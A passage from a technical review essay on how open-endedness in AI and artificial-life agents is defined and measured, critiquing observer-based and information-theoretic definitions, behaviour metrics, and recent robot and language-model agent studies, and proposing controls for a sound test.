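| Fair coin, scored 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | No | No |
| Random walk on an endless line | n | 1, 10, 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Random walk that drifts back to a centre | (1 − 0.81ⁿ) / 0.19 | 1, 4.62, 5.26 | Yes | Only if the observer has perfect precision |
| Food that changes sides with probability 0.1 | 0.25 × (1 − 0.64ⁿ) | 0.09, 0.247, 0.25 | Yes | No |
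| Counting upwards | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes |

The coin fails because the observer's prediction error never changes. If the observer has to estimate the coin's bias from the average of t tosses, the error is 0.25 × (1 + 1/t). This error falls as t grows, so the coin is learnable, but it isn't novel because all future tosses are still equally hard to predict.

The animal that drifts back to the centre can never get more than ten units away, and the error can't exceed about 5.26. The animal still passes for the technical reason that novelty only requires the error to keep rising, by however small an amount. Between 100 and 101 steps ahead, the error rises by less than a billionth.

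The food that changes sides passes in the same way, although it has only two possible states, so this definition does not require infinite variety. The two definitions also give opposite results for the last two rows. The food is novel and learnable, but the observer soon stops seeing new states. Counting is completely predictable, even though it always produces a new number.

One repair would require the error to grow without limit. This excludes the last three rows, but the plain random walk still passes. The problem is that the observer learns where the animal is but nothing about how it moves. After ten steps or a million, the expected error one step ahead is still 1. A better test might be whether experience improves predictions made equally far ahead. The random walk would fail this test because the observer has nothing left to learn about its rule.

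Hughes and colleagues call their learnability condition "rather strict" and suggest a weaker version, in which seeing more artifacts only has to be unlikely to make a prediction worse:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

where δ is a small probability. The random walk fails this version. When the target is about 100 steps away, seeing one more step makes the prediction worse 46% of the time, because the animal has often just moved away from where it will end up. But the condition would also exclude much of what we normally call learning, since one more observation of anything noisy often makes a particular prediction worse. It isn't really weaker, because it replaces a condition on the average error with one on the errors themselves.

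They also restate the definition in terms of compression. Given a fixed history, later artifacts must take more bits to describe, but an artifact must take fewer bits when the observer has seen more of the history. If we average over the animal's random steps, the walk also passes this test. Its position 100 steps ahead takes about 4.4 bits to describe, and its position 10,000 steps ahead takes about 7.7 bits.

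By contrast, the measure in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) counts new patterns only if the system also stays in them for a long time. For a system that ends up in a single cycle, the score after T steps is roughly the cycle's length divided by T, so a cycle of 1,000 states scores 0.001 after a million steps. The score also tends to zero for a random walk on a finite set of states, even a slow one that often stays where it is. The random walk's score fits the intuition that wandering isn't open-ended, but every finite deterministic system also scores zero in the long run.

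### What the observer decides

Hughes and colleagues could reply that nobody finds a random walk interesting. Their definition has no separate condition for interest because they think the observer's choice of error measure already expresses it. A student who reads papers for their methods will ignore the font, so errors in predicting the font don't count. Similarly, if an observer cares about the animal's next step instead of its position, the walk is a series of coin flips to that observer and does not meet the definition.

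This reply makes the result depend heavily on the choice of error measure, which the definition doesn't restrict much. It requires only that the observer fix the measure in advance, without knowing anything about the system, so that the observer can't ignore the real artifacts and judge imaginary ones instead. Squared error in position meets this requirement and is an ordinary way to measure how well someone predicts an animal's movements.

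Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's knowledge. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn from them, an aerospace engineering student finds them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new in them. Similarly, a program that teaches itself Go isn't open-ended for an observer who already knows perfect play, and for an average player it is open-ended only until its style becomes too strange to learn from.

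Memory is another limit, because a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the early ones. Forgetting what a derivative is makes the chain rule harder to understand, so a longer history stops helping and learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues therefore think a superhuman AI might judge itself open-ended for longer than people would. For safety, they want human observers to take priority.

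The definition also allows for observers with limited time. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if it meets both conditions for all t and T below τ. The paper's example is AdA, a Google DeepMind agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks. AdA showed little that was new after about a month, so that is its horizon. But the formula doesn't work as written over a finite period, because novelty requires every artifact, including the last, to be followed by one that is harder to predict. A workable version would have to specify how much the prediction error must rise over the period, and how steadily.

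It is unclear whether defining open-endedness relative to an observer makes it subjective. Hughes and colleagues point out that, for a given observer, the claim that a system is open-ended is objective and testable. They add that observers whose predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation of the data, would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so real observers may keep disagreeing.

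*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from that limitation. It defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and separates this from the data's random content. The same data can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power. The random walk presumably has very little epiplexity however long it runs, because its rule fits in one sentence. Epiplexity would therefore be a better way to express what the walk lacks than the observer's taste.

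Limiting the observer also changes the result for the food, which meets the definition only if the observer can make predictions of unlimited precision. The probability of finding the food on a given side n visits ahead is 0.5 plus or minus 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ. An ordinary computer rounds this to exactly 0.5 once n reaches about 170, so the expected error stops rising there.

An agent can also be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues call such an agent a "proxy observer" when it uses its observations to improve itself, as a Go program does when it plays against its own strategy. The frozen predictor that Lewandowski and colleagues use to measure interactivity has a similar role. But an agent that judges itself has limited memory and precision, like any other finite observer.

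### The information that reward requires

Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy raise a more basic objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. An agent could produce novel and learnable policies forever, as in a random walk, without learning anything that improves its performance. They propose measuring the useful information an agent needs, without reference to an observer.

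Their definition applies to bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action A and receives a reward that depends on the action, on chance and on some unknown facts about the world, θ. The actions don't change the world, so there are no states to keep track of. The bit-equivalent of a level of reward ρ is the least information about θ that an action must carry to earn ρ on average:

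B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with expected reward of at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action. "Inf" means the minimum, or the lower limit that the information can approach if there is no minimum. Zhu and Van Roy measure the bit-equivalent in nats, despite its name.

Suppose a drop of water is equally likely to be in either of two dishes. A mouse with no information about which dish holds the water finds it half the time, so an expected reward of 0.5 has a bit-equivalent of zero. To find the water nine times in ten, the mouse needs at least 0.37 nats of information. To find it every time, the mouse needs ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the highest bit-equivalent any reward in this problem can have.

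Zhu and Van Roy then convert the expected reward at each step to its bit-equivalent and average over the first T steps. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T, meaning that for some constant c > 0 the average is at least cT for all large T. An agent that achieves this is doing open-ended learning.

### Why ordinary bandits fail

The simplest bandit problem has a finite set of actions, A. Naming one of them takes at most ln |A| nats, so no choice can carry more useful information than that. With ten slot machines, the average bit-equivalent can never exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

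This is true even if the agent learns an unlimited amount. Suppose each machine always pays its own fixed amount, a real number between 0 and 1. After one pull, the agent knows that machine's payout to infinitely many decimal places, so it has gained infinite information about the world. But it still needs only 2.3 nats to pick the best machine.

An infinite supply of machines doesn't help much. If their average payouts are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent can't tell untried machines apart. After T pulls, it has tried at most T machines, and choosing one of those takes at most ln T nats. This bound grows far more slowly than linearly, from 13.8 nats after a million pulls to 20.7 after a billion.

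Other standard problems fail because the agent learns too slowly. If the reward is a weighted sum of d unknown quantities plus normally distributed noise, the total information the agent can gather grows only as d ln T. An action can't carry more information about the world than the agent has gathered, so the bit-equivalent can't grow faster. Zhu and Van Roy prove that, under the usual assumptions, the bit-equivalent also grows more slowly than linearly when the reward is an unknown smooth function of the action. The agent soon learns the broad shape of such a function, and finer details matter less and less.

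### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy get linear growth from a bandit with an endless row of switches. At each step, the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values plus noise. The values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Turning on an unknown switch therefore loses 1 on average, but about 16% of switches have positive values. An agent that knows the first m switches can turn on only those with positive values and expect about 0.083m per step, or about 83 if it knows 1,000. It can always raise this expected reward by learning more switches.

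They prove that each unit of reward costs at least 2 nats. Suppose the agent turns on x switches on average. Without information, it loses x. With I nats of information, it can choose better switches, but the gain is at most √(2Ix). The reward is therefore at most

√(2Ix) − x

which is highest at x = I/2, where it equals I/2. Earning a reward of ρ thus requires at least 2ρ nats. Knowing only which of the first m switches are good is enough to earn 0.083m, and this gives an upper limit of roughly 5.3 nats per unit of reward. Reward and useful information therefore grow together.

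Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here. The agent draws a plausible value for every switch from its current beliefs and acts as if those values were true. It will draw positive values for infinitely many untried switches and try to turn them all on, which isn't allowed. Limiting the agent to the first M switches avoids this, but its expected reward falls without limit as M grows. If M stays fixed, the agent can choose among only 2^M actions, so its bit-equivalent can't exceed M ln 2.

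The method works if M grows at the right speed. Zhu and Van Roy's agent divides time into periods that double in length, and the number of switches it considers grows in proportion to the length of the period, so it has time to learn about new switches before it adds more. Its reward grows linearly with time, so its average bit-equivalent does too, and they prove that no agent can do better than linear growth. The constants in their proof are very conservative, allowing only about one new switch for every 20,000 steps. The designer also has to choose the schedule in advance, which Zhu and Van Roy regard as a limitation.

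The bandit is still open-ended in another version, where an S-shaped function converts the sum of the values into a reward between 0 and 1. Each tenfold cut in the gap between the agent's reward and 1 raises the lower limit on the bit-equivalent by 4.6 nats. The proof uses an agent that learns one switch per step, without noise. By step 1,000, its expected reward is within 10⁻²⁴ of the maximum. By this definition, the agent is still gaining useful information at a steady rate, but its reward is improving too little for anyone to detect.

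### A robot with eight joints

The limit on finite actions applies directly to a body. A robot that has eight joints and can apply one of five torques at each has 5⁸, or 390,625, possible actions at each step. The bit-equivalent of any reward it can earn from a single choice is therefore at most 8 ln 5, or 12.9 nats. This limit does not depend on how long the robot runs or how much memory it has.

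The ceiling rises if a whole sequence of movements counts as one choice. A sequence of k steps allows up to 12.9 × k nats. If the robot moves ten times a second, that is 129 nats for a one-second sequence and about 11 million nats for a full day. If sequences can keep getting longer, there is no ceiling, so the body sets a limit only after someone decides how long a single choice lasts.

Memory sets a limit that longer sequences can't remove. Zhu and Van Roy's argument that an action can't carry more information than the agent's history also works for an agent that has to compress its history into n bits. Everything the agent knows about θ has to pass through that memory, so no choice can carry more than n ln 2 nats. For k-step sequences, the full limit is

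B ≤ min(12.9k, n ln 2)

With a 300-bit memory, the limit is 208 nats, and sequences longer than 16 steps can't raise it. So no agent with a fixed-size memory can do open-ended learning in Zhu and Van Roy's sense, even in the insatiable bandit. Their agent succeeds because its memory can grow forever.

The definition also needs a reward, so it is a poor fit for a proposal that rejects extrinsic reward as the top objective. We could instead use the entropy of the robot's own actions as the reward. If all 390,625 actions are safe, the robot gets the highest possible entropy, 12.9 nats per choice, by choosing at random. This requires no information about the world, so the bit-equivalent is zero. Information becomes useful only if the robot has to find out which actions are fatal or which places offer more choices. In a finite world with fixed laws, it will eventually learn this, and the best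 occupancy policy will then stay the same.

The two ideas of open-endedness also lead to different conclusions in the insatiable bandit. Once the agent is confident about a switch, it sets that switch the same way almost every time. Its behaviour with familiar switches becomes fixed, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues see as the main failing of reward maximisation. But the agent never stops learning useful things. An agent that flips every switch at random would avoid fixed behaviour without needing to learn anything.

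### Limits of memory, body and time

A finite agent can meet Sigaud and colleagues' definition only if tokens can grow longer without limit or the observer forgets old ones. It can meet Hughes and colleagues' definition with just two states, but only if the observer has unlimited precision, and we learn almost nothing about the agent from this result. It can't meet Zhu and Van Roy's definition at all. The strict definitions therefore either exclude every real agent or include some for the wrong reasons.

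It makes sense to restate these definitions relative to the limits of real agents. Adams and colleagues already chose a relative standard for their recurrence test because "unbounded" isn't well defined for finite systems. Zhu and Van Roy's definition is probably the easiest to adapt. We could require the average bit-equivalent to be at least cT for every T from a stated starting time until the agent's life ends or it reaches the limit set by its memory and body. We would have to fix c in advance, because any agent that learns something useful meets the condition if c is small enough.

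For many agents, the memory limit would hardly matter. A robot that stored 10 bits of useful information per second would take about 25 years to fill one gigabyte. If the robot wears out after ten years, it can keep learning at a steady rate until then, and no experiment on it could distinguish a gigabyte of memory from an infinite memory.

The share of capacity an agent uses is a poor measure on its own. A mouse with one bit of memory that always remembers where the food is uses 100% of its capacity, while a person who learns new skills for 80 years may use a much smaller share. Dividing by the number of possible actions has a similar problem. If the eight-jointed robot's designer allows ten torques per joint instead of five, the maximum rises from 12.9 to 18.4 nats, and the robot's relative score may fall even though it has lost no ability. It would be better to report the useful information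 itself, along with the memory, the list of actions and the time span.

Another question is whether to count information that an agent uses and then forgets. When food changes sides with probability 0.1 between visits, a mouse that tracks it perfectly takes in about 0.33 nats of new, useful information per visit for ever, although it never needs more than 0.69 nats (one bit) at once. Zhu and Van Roy's definition doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the unknown facts stay fixed, and they call changing environments an important next step. If a definition counted the total flow of useful information, a finite agent could satisfy it for ever, but so could the mouse. Requiring the information needed for a single choice to keep growing would exclude the mouse, but a finite agent could meet that requirement only until its memory was full.

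## Measuring open-ended behaviour in artificial agents

Formal definitions of open-endedness mostly concern what an agent does over unlimited time, but in practice researchers record an agent for hours or weeks and compute a score from the recording. All the usual scores can be high for agents that few people would call open-ended.

### Entropy and coverage

To measure policy entropy, researchers record the probability the agent gives to each available action, compute the entropy of these probabilities at every step, and average the results. If they can't read the probabilities, as with an animal, they estimate them from how often the agent chose each action in each situation.

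An agent can reach the maximum policy entropy by jittering. Suppose a robot on a long track receives 50 commands a second, each of which moves it one millimetre left or right. If it picks every command by coin flip, its policy entropy is 0.69 nats per command, the maximum for two options. After an hour it will typically be only about 42 centimetres from its start, because most of its steps cancel out. A second robot flips a coin once every ten seconds and moves in the chosen direction until the next flip. Its entropy per command is 500 times lower, but after an hour it will typically be 9.5 metres from its start.

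Coverage and visitation entropy describe where the agent goes rather than how it chooses. Researchers divide the possible states into cells and record which cell the agent is in at each step. Coverage is the share of cells the agent visits at least once, and visitation entropy is the entropy of the distribution of its time across the cells. Both measures depend heavily on cell size. In an hour, the jittering robot visits several hundred cells if they are one millimetre long, but only one or two if they are a metre long.

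A fixed routine can also get a perfect score. A robot that patrols 100 squares in the same order forever has full coverage and a visitation entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, the maximum for 100 squares. If the recorded state includes a television screen, an agent can keep reaching new cells by sitting in front of static.

### Counting skills

Another approach is to count the different things an agent can do. Skill discovery, the kind of objective that best matched the movements of fruit flies, trains one policy to perform a fixed number of skills. The agent receives a random skill number k and acts. A second network, the discriminator, then uses the resulting behaviour o to estimate the probability q(k|o) that the number was k. The agent's reward is

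ln q(k|o) − ln p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of guessing k by chance. With 100 skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess, and ln 100, or 4.6 nats, if it is certain and right.

*COLLIE* (2026) explains that rewarding an agent for skills that are easy to tell apart doesn't encourage it to reach a wider range of states. A robot can earn the full reward by standing still in 100 different poses. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, ran into this problem with a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. They trained 100 skills in four ways, which differed in what the discriminators observed, and ran each skill for 20 seconds. They divided the range of each component of the robot's velocity, rotation and tilt into 50 bins. Their coverage score is the share of bins the robot reached, averaged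 over these components.

| What the discriminators observed | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocity and rotation | 42.9% |
| Velocity, rotation and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocity, rotation, tilt and joints | 22.2% |
| The same, divided among three separate discriminators | 58.7% |

In the third version the reward rose fastest, but most of the skills consisted of standing still in different poses. Separate discriminators reduce the reward for such skills because the agent receives the average of the rewards from each discriminator. If 100 motionless poses differ only in their joint angles, one discriminator can identify the skill with certainty and the other two do no better than chance, so the agent gets 1.5 nats instead of 4.6. The skills from the fourth version varied in pose, gait and speed, and also worked on the real robot.

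The coverage score treats each quantity separately, so a robot that visited only the diagonal of a 50-by-50 grid of two quantities would score 100% despite reaching 2% of the combinations. The score also leaves out joint angles, so it misses much of the variety in the motionless poses. Cui and colleagues report one figure per method and do not say how much it varies between training runs.

The designers chose the number of skills, 100, in advance, so it is not a finding either. They also penalised collisions, high torque and vertical movement, among other things, which discourages jumping. *SkillPlug* (2026), which extracts reusable skills for robot manipulation, tried two, four and six skills and found that setting the number too high mainly added near-duplicates. To catch repetitive loops, *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) uses a simpler count, the number of types of action an agent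 performs. This exposes an agent stuck on one action, but not one that endlessly repeats the same sequence of 20 types, which would score 20.

### Comparing what behaviours achieve

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, compare behaviours by their results. Their system evolves a population of reward functions and trains a policy for each. One language model examines the population and proposes what to try next, and another writes the new reward functions as code. The system then scores every policy under every reward function. It keeps a reward function only if the policy trained on it scores at least as well under it as any other policy and better than a random policy.

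A policy's scores under all the rewards form its profile. To make different rewards comparable, Bolouri and colleagues rescale the scores for each reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. They measure diversity as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two profiles, averaged over pairs. In a card environment and three simulated bodies, the final diversity was 1.8 times that of a version without the planning model and 2.5 times that of a version that wrote each reward independently.

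The rescaling can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two nearly identical policies in a population score 10.01 and 10.00 under the first reward, and 10.00 and 10.01 under the second. Their rescaled profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the highest possible diversity. Both policies may also easily beat a random policy.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the variety was real. For each method, Bolouri and colleagues froze 15 policies and trained a controller to switch between them on ten card tasks, which they had fixed before evolution began. After 10,000 episodes, the controller that used the Habitats policies won more often than not against policies that had trained on the task itself for 20,000 episodes. This comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the 15 policies, but a set of near-duplicates would probably not have given the controller this advantage.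 The runs lasted only 6 or 15 generations, too few to show whether new behaviours would keep appearing.

### Activity statistics and neutral shadows

Artificial-life researchers have developed a measure for populations that controls for chance, which Channon describes in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*. The researcher chooses components, such as genes or species, and records which of them exist at each step. A component's activity is the number of steps it has existed so far. Total activity is the sum over all components that still exist, so three surviving genes that have existed for 100, 40 and 10 steps give a total of 150.

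This total can grow for ever without anything new happening, since ten useless genes that never die out add ten to it at every step. The researcher therefore runs a neutral shadow, a copy of the population in which births and deaths happen at the same times but to individuals picked at random. A gene gains a point for each step when it exists only in the real population and loses one for each step when it exists only in the shadow. Genes that survive equally well in both score nothing. The researcher regularly resets the shadow to match the real population, so that differences between the two don't build up.

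A system passes if its total and median adjusted activity grow without limit and new components keep proving useful. A component counts as useful once its score exceeds the size of the most negative score in the population. Channon reports that Stout and Spector tried to get false passes from systems with random drift, fixed goals and regularly changing goals, but none passed. Channon's own program, Geb, was the only self-contained artificial system that had passed.

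Subtracting the shadow can reverse a result, as it did in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026). De Pinho and Sinapayen simulated creatures that eat one another and clone themselves, in 20 runs of two million steps each. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs and levelled off in four, while the trend was unclear in the other eight. After they subtracted the shadow, activity didn't grow in any run, and hardly any new genes proved useful. They judged the curves by eye and counted each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene. They think the simulation might still pass the tests if they counted individuals or species instead.

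The same idea could work for a single agent if the components were its skills. The shadow would be a copy that gained and lost skills whenever the agent did, but with the lost skills picked at random. If the agent's skills lasted no longer than the shadow's, the agent would not be selecting the useful ones.

Stepney and Hickinbotham doubt that any fixed measure of open-endedness can be enough. Every measure relies on a model of what the system does, and they argue that an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) summarises their example, Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which evolving molecules resist parasites. Stepney and Hickinbotham started with general measures, then designed specific ones for the innovations they noticed. They also want researchers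 to concentrate on the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of only quantifying it.

If they are right, a flat curve can't prove that an agent has stopped innovating. For example, researchers can't tell from a log of a robot's positions that it has started to signal with sounds. But designing a measure after seeing the behaviour makes success too easy, because any long record contains something unusual. Researchers can reduce this risk by designing the measure on one set of runs and then applying it to new runs and their shadows.

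### Judgements by people and language models

People or language models can read a record of what an agent did and label or rate its activities. They can notice kinds of novelty that nobody planned to count.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had instructions to be curious but no task. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there, building towers, bowling the rock at cubes and laying out constellations. A language model labelled these activities from a fixed list, and a language-model judge rated episodes from 0 to 100 for signs of play, such as rules the agent had made up.

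As Cloos and colleagues point out, a fixed list limits how much variety the count can show, so the curve has to level off even if an agent keeps inventing new activities. A finer list could overstate variety. One agent spent the second half of its run laying out a different pattern every hour with the same cubes, rock and ring, and a list with an entry for each pattern would count that one skill many times. The judge also reads the agent's own comments, so an agent that announces a "huge finding" may score higher than one that makes the same discovery without comment.

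Human review can be much stricter. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that AI agents produced for AI research and development tasks. After manual review, only three solutions (1.2%) kept the label "novel", while 111 combined several established techniques. The tasks rewarded agents for improving a score, so the result may not apply to open-ended research.

### PEPA: a robot that sets its own goals

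Liu, Li and colleagues claimed in *PEPA* (March 2026) that their robot meets a formal criterion for open-ended evolution. The robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2-W with wheels and an arm. Its designers describe its personality in three sentences. Once a day, a large language model reads these sentences and the robot's memories of the day, sets new goals and adjusts the reward function. A small model on the robot then chooses among 19 actions, including resting, moving to a place and expressing an emotion.

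The real robot used lifts, climbed stairs and recharged itself. Liu and colleagues studied how its behaviour developed by running five personalities in a simple simulator for three days each. Every version ran out of battery on the first day. By the third, all lasted 24 hours and had between 72% and 100% of their charge left. The "lazy" robot's share of rest rose from 14.5% to 49.8%, and the "playful" robot's share of exploration fell from 29.2% to 17.1%. The "cautious" robot never explored.

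Adams and colleagues' criterion is that a system goes longer without repeating itself than it could in isolation. Liu and colleagues say that their robot meets this criterion if it generates an unbounded sequence of distinct goals and never follows the same trajectory for two of them. A sequence of distinct goals is far too weak to show that the robot meets the criterion.

Distinct goals are easy to produce. Of the 30 daily goals that Liu and colleagues list, 18 are about battery or energy use. For example, the playful robot first had to stop exploring when its battery fell below 35%, and a day later the limit was 40%. If a rule moved this limit halfway towards 50% every day, the robot would have a new goal each day for ever (45%, 47.5% and so on) without learning anything. Distinct trajectories are just as easy to produce, because a real robot never drives to its charger along exactly the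 same path twice.

Three days are also too short for the original test. At one action per second, the robot takes only 259,200 steps. An isolated counterpart with n bits of memory has a limit of 2^n steps, so the robot could exceed that limit only if it had 17 bits of memory or fewer, about enough to store two letters of text. Liu and colleagues also don't test for innovation, Adams and colleagues' second condition.

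The experiment shows that the robot can learn from its failures. When Liu and colleagues replaced both models with one small model on the robot, the robot lasted an average of only 2.85 hours on the third day. But they didn't compare PEPA with a fixed rule to recharge at 40% battery, which might have kept the robot running just as well. They acknowledge that the fixed list of actions limits how new the robot's behaviour can be.

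### TerraLingua: texts that build on other texts

In *TerraLingua* (2026), also from March, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin studied populations of language-model agents. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where food is usually scarce. The agents can send messages, give or steal energy, reproduce, and leave texts that other agents can read, edit or destroy. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, and a run lasts at most 3,000. The language model's weights never change, so the population can retain what it learns only in these texts, in messages or in the agents' short private notes.

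After each run, a different language model rates each text's novelty from 0 to 5 relative to all earlier texts in that run, and identifies which earlier texts influenced it. The most useful control is a version in which agents can write texts but can't see any. The table compares averages over five runs of each version.

| | Texts visible | Texts invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run (steps) | 1,671 | 2,251 |
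| Texts per agent | 5.31 | 3.29 |
| Share of texts with novelty above 4.2 | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| Complexity score | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When the texts were visible, agents often extended them. In one run, early proposals to collaborate grew into a formal protocol for sharing energy and then into a detailed master plan. The longest chain of influence in a run averaged 175 texts. The chains stayed short when the texts were invisible, but this follows almost directly from the design, since agents can't build on texts they can't read.

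*TerraLingua* sensibly requires texts to last, build on one another and become more complex, as well as be novel, which would exclude random noise. But the complexity scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show that complexity kept rising. The novelty scores also depend heavily on timing. The note "Hello, I'm alive!" got the top score of 5 at the start of a run, although a language model could easily write it without a society.

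### Training data or experience?

A language-model agent can produce something that is new to its simulated world but common in its training data. The agents in *TerraLingua* wrote wikis, protocols and manifestos, all familiar human inventions. Even when they couldn't see one another's texts, the share of highly novel texts was still more than half that in the main version.

The agents could still exchange messages, so the control removed only one kind of interaction, and the result doesn't mean that half of the novelty came from training data. A new text is also less likely to stand out in a longer run with more texts, which may have lowered the share of highly novel texts in the version with invisible texts. But run length can't be the whole explanation, because when the prompt encouraged creativity, populations died out after only 108 steps on average, and still only 0.19% of their texts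 were highly novel.

A better control would use the same model outside the world, with no other agents and no history. Researchers could have it write the same number of texts from the same instructions, then ask a judge to compare these with the agents' texts without knowing which were which. Interaction would not be needed to explain any kind of text that appeared in both collections.

Cloos and colleagues come closer to separating the two sources. After 30 hours on the island, the agents attempted four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. They generally did better than agents with no experience of the island. The researchers then edited the experienced agents' notes. Deleting the description of a technique made an agent worse at the task that required that technique, and deleting a false belief made an agent better. Since the underlying model was the same,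 these effects must come from what the agents had written on the island.

Some of this knowledge was very specific. Twelve of the 13 agents recorded how to combine jumping with moving, and the other never got onto a raised platform. Some agents also found an effective technique that the simulator's designers didn't know was possible. But the ideas for bowling and constellations clearly came from human culture. The agents seem to have got most of their activities from training data and much of their skill from experience.

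Human users can be a third source of novelty. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In interviews, owners whose agents produced the most novel output valued novelty for its own sake more than other owners did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a score based on an agent's posts may partly measure its owner's taste.

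### What a sound test would need

To find out whether a household robot is still developing new behaviour in its third month, researchers first have to specify an observer and a time span. The observer could be a prediction program with fixed memory that receives the robot's joint angles and position ten times a second for 90 days. A behaviour could count as new if the program predicts it badly at first but learns to predict it from further examples, and if the robot performs it again on later days. The researchers should set these rules before the robot starts.

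The researchers also need two controls with the same body in the same kind of home. One is an agent that acts at random, which shows how much novelty the body and the home produce without any learning. It should sometimes repeat the same action for several seconds, because an agent that only jitters would be too easy to beat. The other is a frozen copy of the robot from the end of the second month. It keeps acting and can remember what it is doing from moment to moment, but its network weights and long-term notes no longer change. For a language-model agent whose weights are already fixed, they would freeze the notes.

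Suppose the robot shows 30 new behaviours in the third month, the frozen copy 22 and the random agent 5. The robot is clearly doing more than moving at random, but only about eight of its new behaviours seem to depend on continued learning. The frozen copy's new behaviours may come from changes in the home, such as new furniture or visitors. Repeated runs would show whether a difference of eight is larger than the normal variation between robots.

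To find out what limits the robot, researchers have to vary its capacity and its body separately. PEPA varied the size of the models but kept the same 19 actions. *TerraLingua* gave agents a history of 20 steps instead of one, but the populations died out sooner (after 755 steps on average instead of 1,671) and each agent wrote fewer texts. More memory therefore doesn't always mean more usable capacity, and researchers should use a simple task to check that an agent can use any capacity they add.

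The table gives invented results for four versions of the household robot. Each figure is the number of new behaviours in the third month, minus the number for a frozen copy of the same version.

| | Original body | Body with a better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Original memory | 8 | 19 |
| Twice the memory | 9 | 31 |

Doubling the robot's memory hardly helps with the original body but makes a large difference with the better hand. This suggests that the body is the main limit at first, and that memory also becomes a limit once the hand improves. Each version needs its own random and frozen controls, because a better hand also produces more new behaviour by accident. If neither change helped, the researchers would have to look for the limit elsewhere, such as in the robot's objective or in a home with little left to discover.
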